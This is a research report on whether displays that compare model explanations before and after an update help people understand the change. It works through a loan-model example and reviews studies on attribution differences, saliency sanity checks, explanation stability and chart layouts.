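# Before-and-after explanation displays for black-box models: do they improve human understanding?

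## What a before-and-after display is, and what would count as helping

A before-and-after explanation display shows explanations of a machine-learning model's decisions from before and after its developers changed the model, so that a person can judge what the change did. Suppose a lender finds that its model has been refusing loans partly because of the applicant's postcode. Its engineers retrain the model to stop it relying on postcode, and a reviewer receives two bar charts, one from each version, for an applicant whom both versions refuse. Each bar represents an item in the application, and its length shows how strongly that item pushed the model towards refusal. The postcode bar is the longest in the old version's chart but has almost vanished in the new one, where the bar for existing debts has grown.

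The reviewer will probably conclude that the retraining worked, and she may be right. But the charts could misrepresent what either version computes, and even accurate charts might not help her judge the new model any better than a plain list of its decisions would. Few experiments have tested such displays directly, so any conclusion about them depends largely on what related experiments measured.

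### Models, changes and displays

The lender's model is a black box to the reviewer, who can see its decisions but not how it makes them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies of explanations, applies the term both to models whose parameters are inaccessible and to models too complex to explain in terms a person could follow. Large neural networks are usually too complex in this sense, so even an engineer who can see every parameter may be in much the same position as the reviewer.

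An intervention is a deliberate change to a model, such as retraining it, correcting the labels in its training data, removing a bias or applying user feedback. It may leave a particular decision unchanged, as in the case of the refused applicant.

The lender's charts are attributions, explanations that score each input feature's contribution to one decision. Rong and colleagues found this type more often than any other in the studies they surveyed. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the regions that contributed most. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have altered the decision. For example, the old version would have granted the loan if the applicant had lived across the river, and the new version would have granted it if she had owed less. Where the model is an agent, a program that acts step by step in some environment, the display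 can show demonstrations, which are recordings of what each version does in a chosen situation. The viewer has to infer the reasons for that behaviour. A display can also include written reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates free-text rationales from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer.

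Designers have arranged this material in sequence, side by side, or as a computed difference. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, used a sequence. Participants judged whether 15 mushrooms were poisonous with the old model's help, were told that the model was updating, and then judged 15 more with a new version's help. With each prediction, they saw the two features that had contributed most to it. They never saw the old version's explanations for the later mushrooms, so they could only compare the new explanations with a pattern they remembered.

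Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, spared their participants that effort by playing recordings of an agent's old and updated versions side by side. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old version's attribution from the new one's, feature by feature. The lender's reviewer would then get a single chart, with a long bar below zero for postcode and a bar above zero for debts. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, combined the two layouts, showing a saliency map from each of two models and a map of the difference between them. Research on perception can partly answer which layout serves a viewer best.

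### Two meanings of "before and after"

In the lender's case, the model changed. "Before-and-after" is also commonly used for studies in which the model stays the same and researchers measure the viewer's opinion before and after an explanation. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2019) did this in an experiment on explanations for a retail forecasting model. Participants answered the same four questions about their attitude to the model near the start of the study and at the end, so any difference in their answers reflected a change in them rather than in the model.

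A similar design compares the same material with and without an added explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 128 people to rate seven visualisations of model behaviour twice, once without added text and once with text by a language model beside them. Participants did the two rounds in random order, so some saw the version with the added text first.

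This report covers only displays of a changed model and counts studies of an unchanged model as indirect evidence. Those studies bear on whether an explanation shifts what people think of a model, but they cannot show whether people can tell that a model has changed, or in which direction. They are easy to miscite as evidence for before-and-after displays, and their titles and abstracts do not always make clear that the model stayed the same.

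Some experiments contain both kinds of before and after. Wang and Yin changed the model halfway through and collected ratings of trust and satisfaction at the midpoint and at the end. A rise in one person's ratings could come from the new explanations, practice at the task, or the announcement of an update. To deal with this, they compared groups. Everyone heard the same announcement, but the new explanations were very similar to the old ones for some participants and very different for others.

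### What a viewer might gain

At a minimum, a helpful display lets the viewer notice that the model has changed. This can be hard without a display. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) studied people who used facial recognition to identify subjects of historical photographs, first in an online experiment and then in a diary study of real use, and reported that users had difficulty noticing when the underlying model had changed. Wang and Yin's participants already knew about the update, so Wang and Yin instead asked how far they agreed that the new version used "very different features" from the old one.

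Judging whether the change was an improvement is harder for the viewer, and it requires the researcher to have a standard for "better". Solomon and colleagues had one because their agent moved around a small board where coloured balls and lava had fixed point values, which participants knew. Even so, an updated agent could score higher on the board where the participant had corrected its moves and lower on average across the 18 boards used as a wider test, so the researchers scored each choice both ways. Similarly, if the lender's new model ignores postcode but misjudges more borrowers, the lender would have to decide what "better" means before anyone could mark the reviewer's answer.

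Researchers often frame this kind of judgement as a model selection task, in which a person says which of two models is better, either overall or on a given case. Choosing the better model on a given case is close to a prediction task.

Prediction proper means saying what the model will do on new cases, as in a simulation task, where the participant sees an input and predicts the model's output. Rong and colleagues list variants in which people predict which of several inputs will get the highest score, how the output will change if one feature increases, or where the model will go wrong. The lender's reviewer could predict the new version's decision for a new applicant, then for the same applicant at an address in a different postcode. If she gets the second prediction right across many applicants, she has learned something about postcode that she can use.

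These outcomes can be roughly ordered from noticing to judging to predicting, and every later experiment can be placed in that order. The order is only rough because a person could learn to predict the new version well without knowing that an old one existed. Success at an earlier stage does not establish success at a later one. For example, a reviewer who sees that the postcode bar has shrunk has noticed a change, but might still be unable to predict the model's decision on the next applicant.

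Trust and satisfaction are separate from noticing, judging and predicting, which all have right answers once the researcher has set a standard. A trust rating of five out of seven can't be marked correct, and a fall in trust may even be the best result if the update made the model worse. Some researchers instead count how often people follow the model's recommendation. Wang and Yin call this objective trust, and it is objective in the sense that it records what people did. It still has no right answer until someone checks whether the recommendation was correct. After that check, Rong and colleagues call frequent agreement with wrong decisions overtrust and infrequent agreement with correct ones undertrust.

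The same caution applies to people's reports of their own understanding, which often differ from what they can do, according to Rong and colleagues. In the experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), one group received explanations it could act on, another received placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but carry no useful information, and another received none. In the test phase, the average error was 2.52 with actionable explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with placebic ones. Satisfaction with the practice phase did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey alone would have given little reason to prefer one kind of explanation over another.

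### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

The outcomes so far describe the viewer, but explanations also have properties of their own. The standard terms for two of these come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing models. Fidelity, which Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Usage has changed a little since then (for Sun, a plausible explanation is one that appears coherent and understandable), but plausibility is still distinct from fidelity. Here, usefulness means only the gain in a viewer's accuracy on a task with a right answer, compared with viewers who had no explanation.

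An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be useless to its reader. The lender could print every multiplication and addition that the new version performed in refusing the applicant. The printout would be accurate, but the reviewer would learn nothing from it about postcode. Real explanations can have milder forms of this problem. Of the seven visualisations that Truss and colleagues tested, participants gave the lowest rating for understanding to a plot that uses position and colour to show every feature's contribution in every case of a dataset at once. The ratings measured only how well participants thought they understood, but they suggest that a rigorous explanation can be hard to read.

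A plausible explanation can also be false. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies the reasons for a model's decision. Such a generator learns to produce text that resembles human reasons. For the lender, it might write that the applicant's debts were too high for her income, as a loan officer sensibly might, when the model's decision was based on her postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible explanation without fidelity may be the worst case there, because its plausibility gives the judge reason to act on it.

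An explanation can help people perform better without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they accept the right answers, reject the wrong ones, and score better than they would without help, even though the highlights contain no true information about how the model works. Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, but the argument requires only some correlation between how good an explanation looks and whether the model is right.

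So a display may not be faithful to the model even if it makes viewers more accurate or they approve of it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of fidelity should not use human judgement at all, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also don't expect any explanation method to be faithful everywhere, so they propose assessing how faithful a method is on particular tasks and kinds of input. For a before-and-after display, this means testing the charts against the two versions of the model and testing the reviewer separately.

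### Control groups

A display's usefulness is the difference between people who see it and a comparison group, so its size depends on what the comparison group is given. People who get "no explanation" can know only that an update happened, or they can also see what the models decided, and these are very different baselines.

A control group that is told only that an update happened shows how well people choose from their prior beliefs alone. Solomon and colleagues gave their control group a text notice after each update, but the experiment then switched to the new version without asking whether participants wanted it, so we have no direct record of how people choose without a display. We can instead estimate a baseline from how often accepting the update would have been correct. In that group, the update improved the agent's average score across boards in 65 per cent of comparisons, so a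 person who accepted every update would have been right about that often. A display whose viewers also chose correctly 65 per cent of the time would therefore show no measurable benefit.

The outputs-only group matters more for explanations, because a list of decisions is itself informative. If the old version refused an applicant and the new version accepts her, the reviewer has learned a lot before looking at any explanation. Im and colleagues built this comparison into their model selection task. One model had learned to detect trains and buses in photographs from correct labels, and the other from wrong labels that marked cars, vans and trucks as the target. The control group saw 32 example images with each model's prediction and confidence but no saliency maps, and still answered correctly about two-thirds of the time, where guessing would give half. The maps help only if people who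 see them do better than this control group.

*Why Does My Model Fail?* asked questions with right answers only of the people who saw explanations, on the ground that nobody can simulate a model without an explanation. That seems too strong, because people can form expectations from past outputs, as the control group of Im and colleagues did. The control group in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an experiment on counterfactual explanations, also saw only the model's predictions. People who see only outputs may even do better than those who also see explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who already knew how to solve a problem judged the model's answers most accurately when they saw the solution and no explanation.

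A placebic group is useful because it separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation on the screen. The researcher also has to decide whether the explanation stays visible during the test. Im and colleagues describe an extreme case, a bird detector whose saliency map highlights the top half of the image when the model has found a bird and the bottom half otherwise. A participant who sees the map can predict every output without understanding the model. For this reason, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) showed explanations during training and withheld them at test time, and Im and colleagues ran their task both ways. Withholding explanations is the stricter test of what a person has learned about a model, but it may be stricter than the lender needs if the reviewer will always have the charts when she decides.

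## What the difference between two explanations says about the model

Checking a before-and-after display against the model starts with a subtraction. Let A be the old version, B the new one, and φ(x) the attribution for a single case x, such as one loan applicant. The attribution difference is

Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x),

worked out feature by feature. If postcode contributed 0.4 to an applicant's score before the retraining and 0.1 after it, its difference is −0.3.

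Many attribution methods follow a sum rule, which ties these numbers to the model's output f(x). The attributions for a case add up to the output for that case minus the model's average output over a reference group, such as all recorded applicants. Applying the rule to both versions and subtracting gives

sum of Δφ(x) = [f_B(x) − f_A(x)] − [average f_B − average f_A].

The bars in a difference chart add up to the change in this applicant's score minus the change in the average score. Subtracting the average can hide an update completely. Suppose the lender adds 0.2 to every score but keeps the approval threshold at 0.5. An applicant who used to score 0.4 now scores 0.6 and gets the loan. But the average has also risen by 0.2, so the bars must add up to zero, and with the standard methods each bar is zero. A reviewer who saw only the charts would think the model hadn't changed.

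### One retraining, two applicants

Suppose the lender's model uses two features, income and a rating of the applicant's postcode, both scaled to average zero. Higher values of either count towards approval. The old version computes 0.6 × income + 0.4 × postcode, and the retrained one computes 0.9 × income + 0.1 × postcode. Both versions have an average score of zero, so each feature's attribution is its weight times its value. Two applicants, Ana and Ben, have the same income but live in different postcodes.

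| | Ana (income 1, postcode 1) | Ben (income 1, postcode −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Score after | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Change in income's attribution | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Change in postcode's attribution | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sum of the changes | 0 | +0.6 |
| Decision | approved both times | refused, then approved |

The sum rule holds for both applicants. Ana's charts change while her score stays the same, and Ben's bars add up to the 0.6 that his score gained. The retraining cut the weight on postcode from 0.4 to 0.1 for both of them, yet the postcode bar in a difference chart points down for Ana and up for Ben. Ben's bar points up because his postcode used to lower his score by 0.4 and now lowers it by 0.1, a gain of 0.3. A reviewer who took an upward bar to mean heavier reliance on postcode would wrongly conclude from Ben's chart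 that the model's reliance had increased.

Suppose next that income and postcode always agree in the lender's records, so every past applicant has either two high values or two low ones. The two versions then give each of these applicants the same score, and the lender cannot use past decisions to distinguish the versions, however many it has on file. The explanations still differ for every one of these applicants. That difference is real because the versions compute different functions and will give different scores when someone like Ben applies.

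This is a fair argument for explanations, since Ana's chart provides a warning that her unchanged decision cannot. But comparing Ben's two decisions would provide the same warning without a chart, and the lender doesn't have to wait for someone like Ben to apply, because an engineer can invent such an applicant and run both versions of the model on him. What a display reveals therefore depends heavily on which cases its designer includes. The same is true of displays made up of situations chosen to show where two agents behave differently.

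### Delta-Audit's 45 comparisons

Hemmat and Fatemi computed attribution differences for 45 pairs of trained models. They used five standard model families and three small public datasets (breast tumours, wines and handwritten digits), with three pairs per family on each dataset. The two models in a pair differed in a setting such as the depth of a decision tree.

Their attributions come from occlusion, which replaces one feature with a typical value from the training data and records how far the score drops. On the lender's model, this gives the same attributions as above. Occlusion attributions stop satisfying the sum rule once features interact. If the score were income multiplied by postcode, setting either one to zero would reduce Ana's score from 1 to 0, so occlusion would attribute 1 to each feature, for a total of 2.

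Hemmat and Fatemi therefore measure the delta conservation error, which is the average gap, over many cases, between the summed attribution differences and the actual change in output. They leave out the change in the average output, so the lender who added 0.2 to everybody's score would get an error of 0.2 even with flawless attributions. That is arguably useful, since the charts would not show the change. A separate measure, behaviour–attribution coupling, is the correlation across cases between the total size of the attribution change, ignoring signs, and the size of the output change. A coupling near 1 means the explanations changed most in the cases where the output changed most.

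For some substantial changes the coupling was almost perfect. When Hemmat and Fatemi changed the kernel of a support vector machine, the function that determines what shapes its decision boundary can take, the coupling was 0.998 on the tumour data and the conservation error was about 6.6. Limiting the trees in a random forest to a depth of five gave a coupling of 0.94 on the same data, but the attributions moved by a total of 78.55 on average and the conservation error was 62.33. The forest's charts changed on roughly the right cases, but adding up their bars would have given a badly wrong figure for the change in score.

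The changes that Hemmat and Fatemi call cosmetic mostly gave the expected results. When they switched the search algorithm in a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case by the most similar recorded ones, the conservation error was exactly zero on all three datasets and the ten most important features stayed the same. This is a weak control because a different search algorithm finds the same neighbours. The two versions are in effect one model, and subtracting a model's explanation from itself gives zero even if the explanation is worthless.

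One cosmetic change to a support vector machine on the wine data still had a coupling of 0.956, higher than some of the structural changes. Correlation does not depend on scale, so it can be high even when both quantities are very small. Coupling therefore means little unless it is reported with the size of the change.

The best values also make the method look better than it usually is. Random forests had an average coupling of 0.81, but the other four families averaged between 0.17 and 0.44. Raising the number of neighbours from five to ten on the digits data produced one of the largest attribution changes, with a coupling of 0.28.

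Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as risky when the attributions change substantially and the coupling falls below 0.2. The example of Ana and Ben is a reason for caution about that rule. The attributions move by a total of 0.6 for each of them, while the score moves by 0.6 for Ben and not at all for Ana, so the size of the attribution change doesn't distinguish them. A repair that did exactly what the lender wanted could also have weak coupling. Hemmat and Fatemi offer their thresholds as engineering defaults, to be calibrated in future studies with people. No human looked at a difference chart in any of the 45 comparisons, so the audit tests the displays as measurements but doesn't test whether they help a reviewer.

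### Finding the cases where the reasons changed

Ben was easy to invent with only two features, but with thirty, somebody has to search for informative cases. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) automates that search. The method uses counterfactuals, which are one kind of contrastive explanation. It starts from cases that both versions classify correctly. For each case, it computes the smallest change to the input that would alter the old version's decision, does the same for the new version, and measures how far apart the two changes are. It ranks the cases with the largest gaps first.

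Under the old version, the smallest change that would get Ana refused is a drop of 0.58 in income and 0.38 in postcode rating. Under the new one, it is a drop of 0.55 in income and only 0.06 in postcode rating. The directions of these two changes are about 27 degrees apart, the same as the angle between the two versions' weights. Artelt and colleagues prove that these angles are always equal for linear models, and they take this as evidence that counterfactuals are a sensible way to measure how far two models differ.

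For a linear model, the angle is the same for every applicant whose decision stayed the same, so ranking by angle can't distinguish between them. The search is more useful for models whose behaviour varies across regions of the data. Finding exact counterfactuals for those models can be slow, so Artelt and colleagues approximate the direction of each route with the model's gradient, the direction in which its score changes fastest.

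Artelt and colleagues tested the search on data where they had arranged the change themselves. In an artificial dataset with two features, the first feature was enough to separate the classes before the update, but the second was also needed afterwards. The counterfactuals changed mainly in the second feature, as they should have. The ten highest-ranked cases out of 200 showed the same pattern with less noise. On smartphone sensor recordings, where the model had to distinguish kinds of walking, the top third of the cases again gave a cleaner pattern. Nobody knew the right answer for these recordings, so the researchers could only judge that the pattern looked plausible.

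The loan example from Artelt and colleagues comes closest to something a reviewer could use. They trained a decision tree on applicants aged 35 or under, then retrained it on applicants of all ages. Under the new tree, some rejected applicants could have got their loan by asking to borrow more, which Artelt and colleagues considered inappropriate. When they retrained with a constraint that kept chosen counterfactuals from the old tree valid, this behaviour almost disappeared. Neither an accuracy figure nor a comparison of attributions that left out the direction of the effect would have exposed the fault.

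However, the search keeps only cases that both versions classify correctly, so it finds people like Ana but misses people like Ben. A lender would still want to see the flipped decisions, even if, as Artelt and colleagues argue, there may be too few after a small update to characterise usefully.

Artelt and colleagues left a user study to later work, and they do not appear to have run it. Two of them co-wrote *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023), which reports an experiment on counterfactuals. People who received counterfactuals did better at a learning task than people who received no explanation, and rated the system as more usable. This is indirect evidence at most, because the experiment did not compare explanations from before and after an update.

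### Randomising a model to see whether its explanation changes

Comparing explanations before and after a model changes assumes that attributions respond to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and at each step computed how similar the saliency map was to the original. A map that stays similar throughout cannot depend much on what the model learned. In a before-and-after display, it would show little or no change after any retraining, whether the model got better or worse.

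Maps made from the plain gradient, which records how much the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, changed substantially when the weights were altered. So did maps from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Its maps stayed nearly the same whatever happened to the weights, and Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no model.

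Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, fell in between. The signs of its values became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several rounds of randomisation. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image shows through even when the gradient is noise. Anyone who compared two such maps by eye could easily conclude that the model had not changed.

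In a more realistic intervention, Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. They thought an analyst could plausibly mistake the network's integrated gradients maps for legitimate explanations. Other researchers have given people deliberately defective models to test whether they actually miss such faults.

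Later work has complicated these 2018 results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a typical test image has only one thing to highlight. A picture of a handwritten digit contains a digit and a blank background, so good maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit. The similarity would then come from the picture, and it would be wrong to blame the explanation method for it.

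To remove the confound, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from a chosen group. In another, they added a shape to a digit and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from a random network's maps. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and did not conclude from the pass that guided backpropagation is reliable.

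Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that the test's scoring favors noise because it rewards dissimilarity. They proved that a map of random values, unrelated to the model, gets close to the best possible score on a standard measure of image similarity. They also cite earlier work finding that integrated gradients fails under the original scoring, which partly discarded the signs of the attributions, but passes when the comparison keeps them.

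Binder and colleagues also showed that a good explanation should keep some of its structure when only part of a network is randomised. When they randomised only the upper layers, the lower layers still filtered out the surface of a lake or a stretch of grass, so that information never reached the layers above. In a network with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer left the scores for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the old scores, and a faithful explanation should barely change when the output barely changes.

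The randomisation test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier and takes their low similarity after randomisation as a sign that they show what the model really sees. Given the findings of Binder and colleagues, that inference needs separate support, because noisy maps would score well too. The 2018 test still supports a narrower conclusion that is useful to anyone building a display. If a map stays the same while the model's outputs change drastically on images where the right map is known to differ, it is unfit for before-and-after comparison. Passing the test proves much less, because a retraining like the lender's changes a network far more subtly than randomisation does.

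### Different methods, different changes

Even two respectable methods can give different accounts of what a retraining changed. To work out income's share of Ana's score, a method has to hide her postcode and fill in a value. It can draw a postcode at random from all applicants, which gives the attributions used so far: 0.6 and 0.4 before the retraining, 0.9 and 0.1 after it. Or it can infer the postcode from her income. If income and postcode always agree in the records, each can be inferred from the other, so either one alone accounts for her whole score. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, then give each feature 0.5 both before and after the retraining.

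Both sets of attributions obey the sum rule, but the display shows postcode losing three-quarters of its influence on Ana's score with random postcodes and no change with inferred ones. Which set to use depends on the lender's purpose. A reviewer who wants to know how the model will treat Ben needs the random draw, because the inferred postcodes always follow the pattern in the records.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues found 84 per cent of the practitioners they studied had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Three widely used methods, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, often gave conflicting explanations across four real-world datasets, and practitioners had no agreed way to settle the conflicts.

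Elangovan and Ting then measured the disagreement between explanations made before and after an actual change to the models. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with most of each network frozen and then with more layers free to adjust (fine-tuning). They made saliency maps at both stages with two related methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. To keep corrected mistakes out of the comparison, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. For each image, they divided the area highlighted at both stages by the area highlighted at either stage, so 1 means no change and 0 means no overlap.

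| Network | Overlap by LayerCAM | Overlap by Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The network that changed least during fine-tuning was InceptionV3 when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 when measured with Grad-CAM++. The two methods differed most for InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, where the overlap between the maps from before and after fine-tuning was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A radiologist shown the LayerCAM maps would probably have concluded that the network still relied on much the same regions, while one shown the Grad-CAM++ maps of the same images would have had reason to doubt it.

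The experiment cannot establish which method was right, because nobody knows how much each network's reliance on different regions changed. It does show that the size of a change in a display depends partly on the method, even between two methods from the same family. Elangovan and Ting recommend checking any claim of stability with several methods, or stating that it holds for one method only. Agreement between methods would give some reassurance about a display, though methods that share a flaw could all be wrong in the same way.

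### A limit on what attributions can establish

A better method would not remove all of these problems, because some follow from the sum rule itself. A model with a single feature, income, shows this. Suppose low, middle and high incomes are equally common. The old version scores them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and the new version scores them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Both average 0.5. For an applicant with a middle income, under the sum rule, income's attribution must be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in both versions, so the difference between the explanations is zero. But if the approval threshold is 0.5, a rise to a high income would keep her approved under the old version and get her refused under the new one.

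Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that obey the sum rule and are linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. Integrated gradients and the common Shapley-based methods meet both conditions. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, using these attributions to infer how it would behave on altered inputs can fail to beat random guessing.

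The theorem concerns what an attribution can guarantee when little else is known about the model. It does not imply that attributions mislead in most real cases, and it does not apply when the class of models is narrow. If the reviewer knows that both of the lender's versions are linear, she can divide each of Ana's attributions by the matching feature value, recover every weight, and predict Ben's scores exactly. She usually doesn't know this much about a black box. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model's behaviour, then running the model repeatedly on inputs that would reveal it. For the single-feature model, the reviewer would only need to raise the applicant's income and read the two new scores.

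### How much changes without an intervention

Even if the display accurately shows how two versions differ, the repair may not have caused the difference. The starting weights and the order of the data vary by chance between training runs, and the lender's engineers may also have used a slightly different sample. If income and postcode always agree in the records, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit the data as well as 0.9 and 0.1. Retraining the model could shift it from the first pair to the second by chance, even if no one tried to remove the postcode effect, and the reviewer would see the same shrinking bar.

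*Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) reports how much models that predict students' results changed when they were retrained on 100 random splits of the same data. In the smallest dataset, with 145 students, the importance that a random forest gave to a feature typically varied by 18 to 41 per cent of its average. In a second dataset the range was 8 to 20 per cent, and one feature's weight in a linear model changed sign in 3 per cent of the splits. In a third, the importances were stable. These figures describe each model as a whole, and attributions for single decisions could well vary more.

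For images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats it as known that saliency maps vary with the random seed used in training. Its method divides each image into regions, ranks them by contribution, and compares the rankings across models. These comparisons stayed fairly steady across seeds for two networks, which suggests that comparing coarse summaries over many images may be safer than comparing one pair of maps.

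Researchers could adapt a procedure from *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) to give displays a baseline. The procedure trains several models of the same kind, each with a different part of the data left out, and measures the distance between their explanations of the same case. It separates the distances where both models were right from those where only one was. If explanations differ as much between models that agree as between models that disagree, a difference between two explanations is poor evidence of a difference in behaviour.

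The lender could do something similar by retraining several times without the repair and recording how far the postcode bar moves by chance. A drop well outside that range would be evidence that the repair had an effect. But that evidence would concern only the chart, and a model can be altered so that its explanation improves while its behaviour does not. The reviewer should therefore also see each version's decision for Ben.

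## How the layout of a comparison affects what viewers see

Even if the lender's charts show both versions accurately, the reviewer still has to spot the difference between them, and the arrangement of the bars can make that easier or harder. Visualisation researchers have mostly tested arrangements on charts of invented numbers rather than model outputs, so their results have no bearing on fidelity, but they do help in choosing between showing two charts and showing a computed difference.

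### Three designs for comparison

*Visual comparison for information visualization* (Gleicher, Albers and colleagues, 2011) surveyed tools for comparing data and found three basic designs, used alone or in combination. Juxtaposition shows the two objects separately, side by side or one after the other. Superposition overlays them in the same space. Explicit encoding computes the relationship between them, for example by subtraction, and draws the result.

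Juxtaposition relies on memory, because the viewer has to find a bar in one chart, remember its length, and find its counterpart in the other. People can hold only about four simple visual features in mind at once, according to research cited in *Face to Face* (Ondov, Jardine and colleagues, 2018), so a chart with a dozen bars forces her to look back and forth. A sequence is harder still, because the first chart is no longer visible. Çetin-Aufricht's lecture slides, *Facet into Multiple Views & Interaction*, give the rule "eyes over memory", meaning that comparing two views on the screen together is less demanding than remembering an earlier one. Wang and Yin's participants had to remember the earlier view.

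An overlay puts matching bars close together, so viewers can see the gap directly, but they have to tell the two versions apart by colour or some other cue. A chart of the differences requires the least memory and searching because the computer has done the subtraction, but it does not show the original values.

That loss matters for Ben, whose difference chart has two identical upward bars. The reviewer would need the original charts to see that income's bar had grown while postcode's had shrunk.

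### Paired bars against drawn differences

In *What's the Difference?* (2018), Srinivasan, Brehmer and colleagues tested a choice much like the one facing the lender's designer. Their 74 participants, all Microsoft employees, answered questions about charts of 12 categories, most with a value for each of two years. Each participant used four designs: paired bars, a chart of the differences alone, and two hybrids that added difference marks to bars. The table gives the share of correct answers.

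| Design | Finding the biggest change | Measuring a named category's change | Finding the earlier year's highest or lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired bars | 83.8% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| Paired bars plus differences | 94.9% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Later year's bars plus differences | 96.3% | 94.3% | 79.1% |
| Differences only | 98.3% | 97.9% | not possible |

Participants missed the biggest change about one time in six with paired bars, but about one time in sixty when the chart showed only the differences. When the question named the category, accuracy was similar across all four designs, although people were slower with paired bars. Drawing the difference therefore seems to help mainly with finding the biggest change. A reviewer who already suspects postcode could probably manage with paired bars, while one who doesn't know where to look has more to gain from a difference chart.

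Participants' preferences didn't match their accuracy. The differences-only chart had the highest score on both questions about change, yet 30 of the 74 participants named it as their least preferred design, more than any other. Sixty-three preferred the paired bars with differences added. Their preferences may have been reasonable, since they were judging the designs across all the tasks and some complained that the differences-only chart lacked context. But asking reviewers which display they like would be a poor way to find out which one best helps them notice a change.

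The difference chart also had no mark for a category with a value in only one year. A display of two model versions has the same problem if retraining removes a feature, or if each chart shows only the most important features and that list changes. The designer then needs another way to show that a feature has appeared or disappeared.

### Why no arrangement is always best

Srinivasan and colleagues put the two bars of each pair next to each other. The lender's reviewer received two separate charts. Ondov and colleagues tested this layout and others in four experiments, each with 50 new participants recruited online. They stacked the charts one above the other, placed them side by side, mirrored them so that the bars extended in opposite directions, overlaid them, or used animation to change one chart into the other.

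In three of the experiments, participants saw the data for a second and a half and had to identify the item that had changed most. Each correct answer made the next trial slightly harder, and each error made it easier by three times as much. The difficulty should settle where a person is right 75 per cent of the time. A better arrangement lets people reach that level with subtler changes.

For charts with seven bars, animation did best and overlaid bars came second. On a scale from 0 to 1, the size of change that participants needed ended at an average of 0.35 with animation, 0.59 with mirrored charts, 0.64 with side-by-side charts and 0.68 with stacked charts. The true gap between animation and these three layouts may be wider, because the program could not raise the size of change above 0.75. Even with larger changes, people using side-by-side charts were right on only 61 per cent of their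 last five trials.

The results varied with the type of chart. When the slopes of lines represented the values, overlaying worked better than every other arrangement, including animation. With ring charts, animation again worked best. Mirroring helped with bars but made no clear difference with slopes or rings.

In the fourth experiment, Ondov and colleagues instead asked participants to choose, from two pairs of bar charts, the pair whose charts were more alike. One pair always had a correlation of 0.2. To pick out the other pair reliably, people needed its correlation to be about 0.70 with mirrored charts, 0.75 with side-by-side charts and 0.82 with stacked ones. Animation no longer had an advantage.

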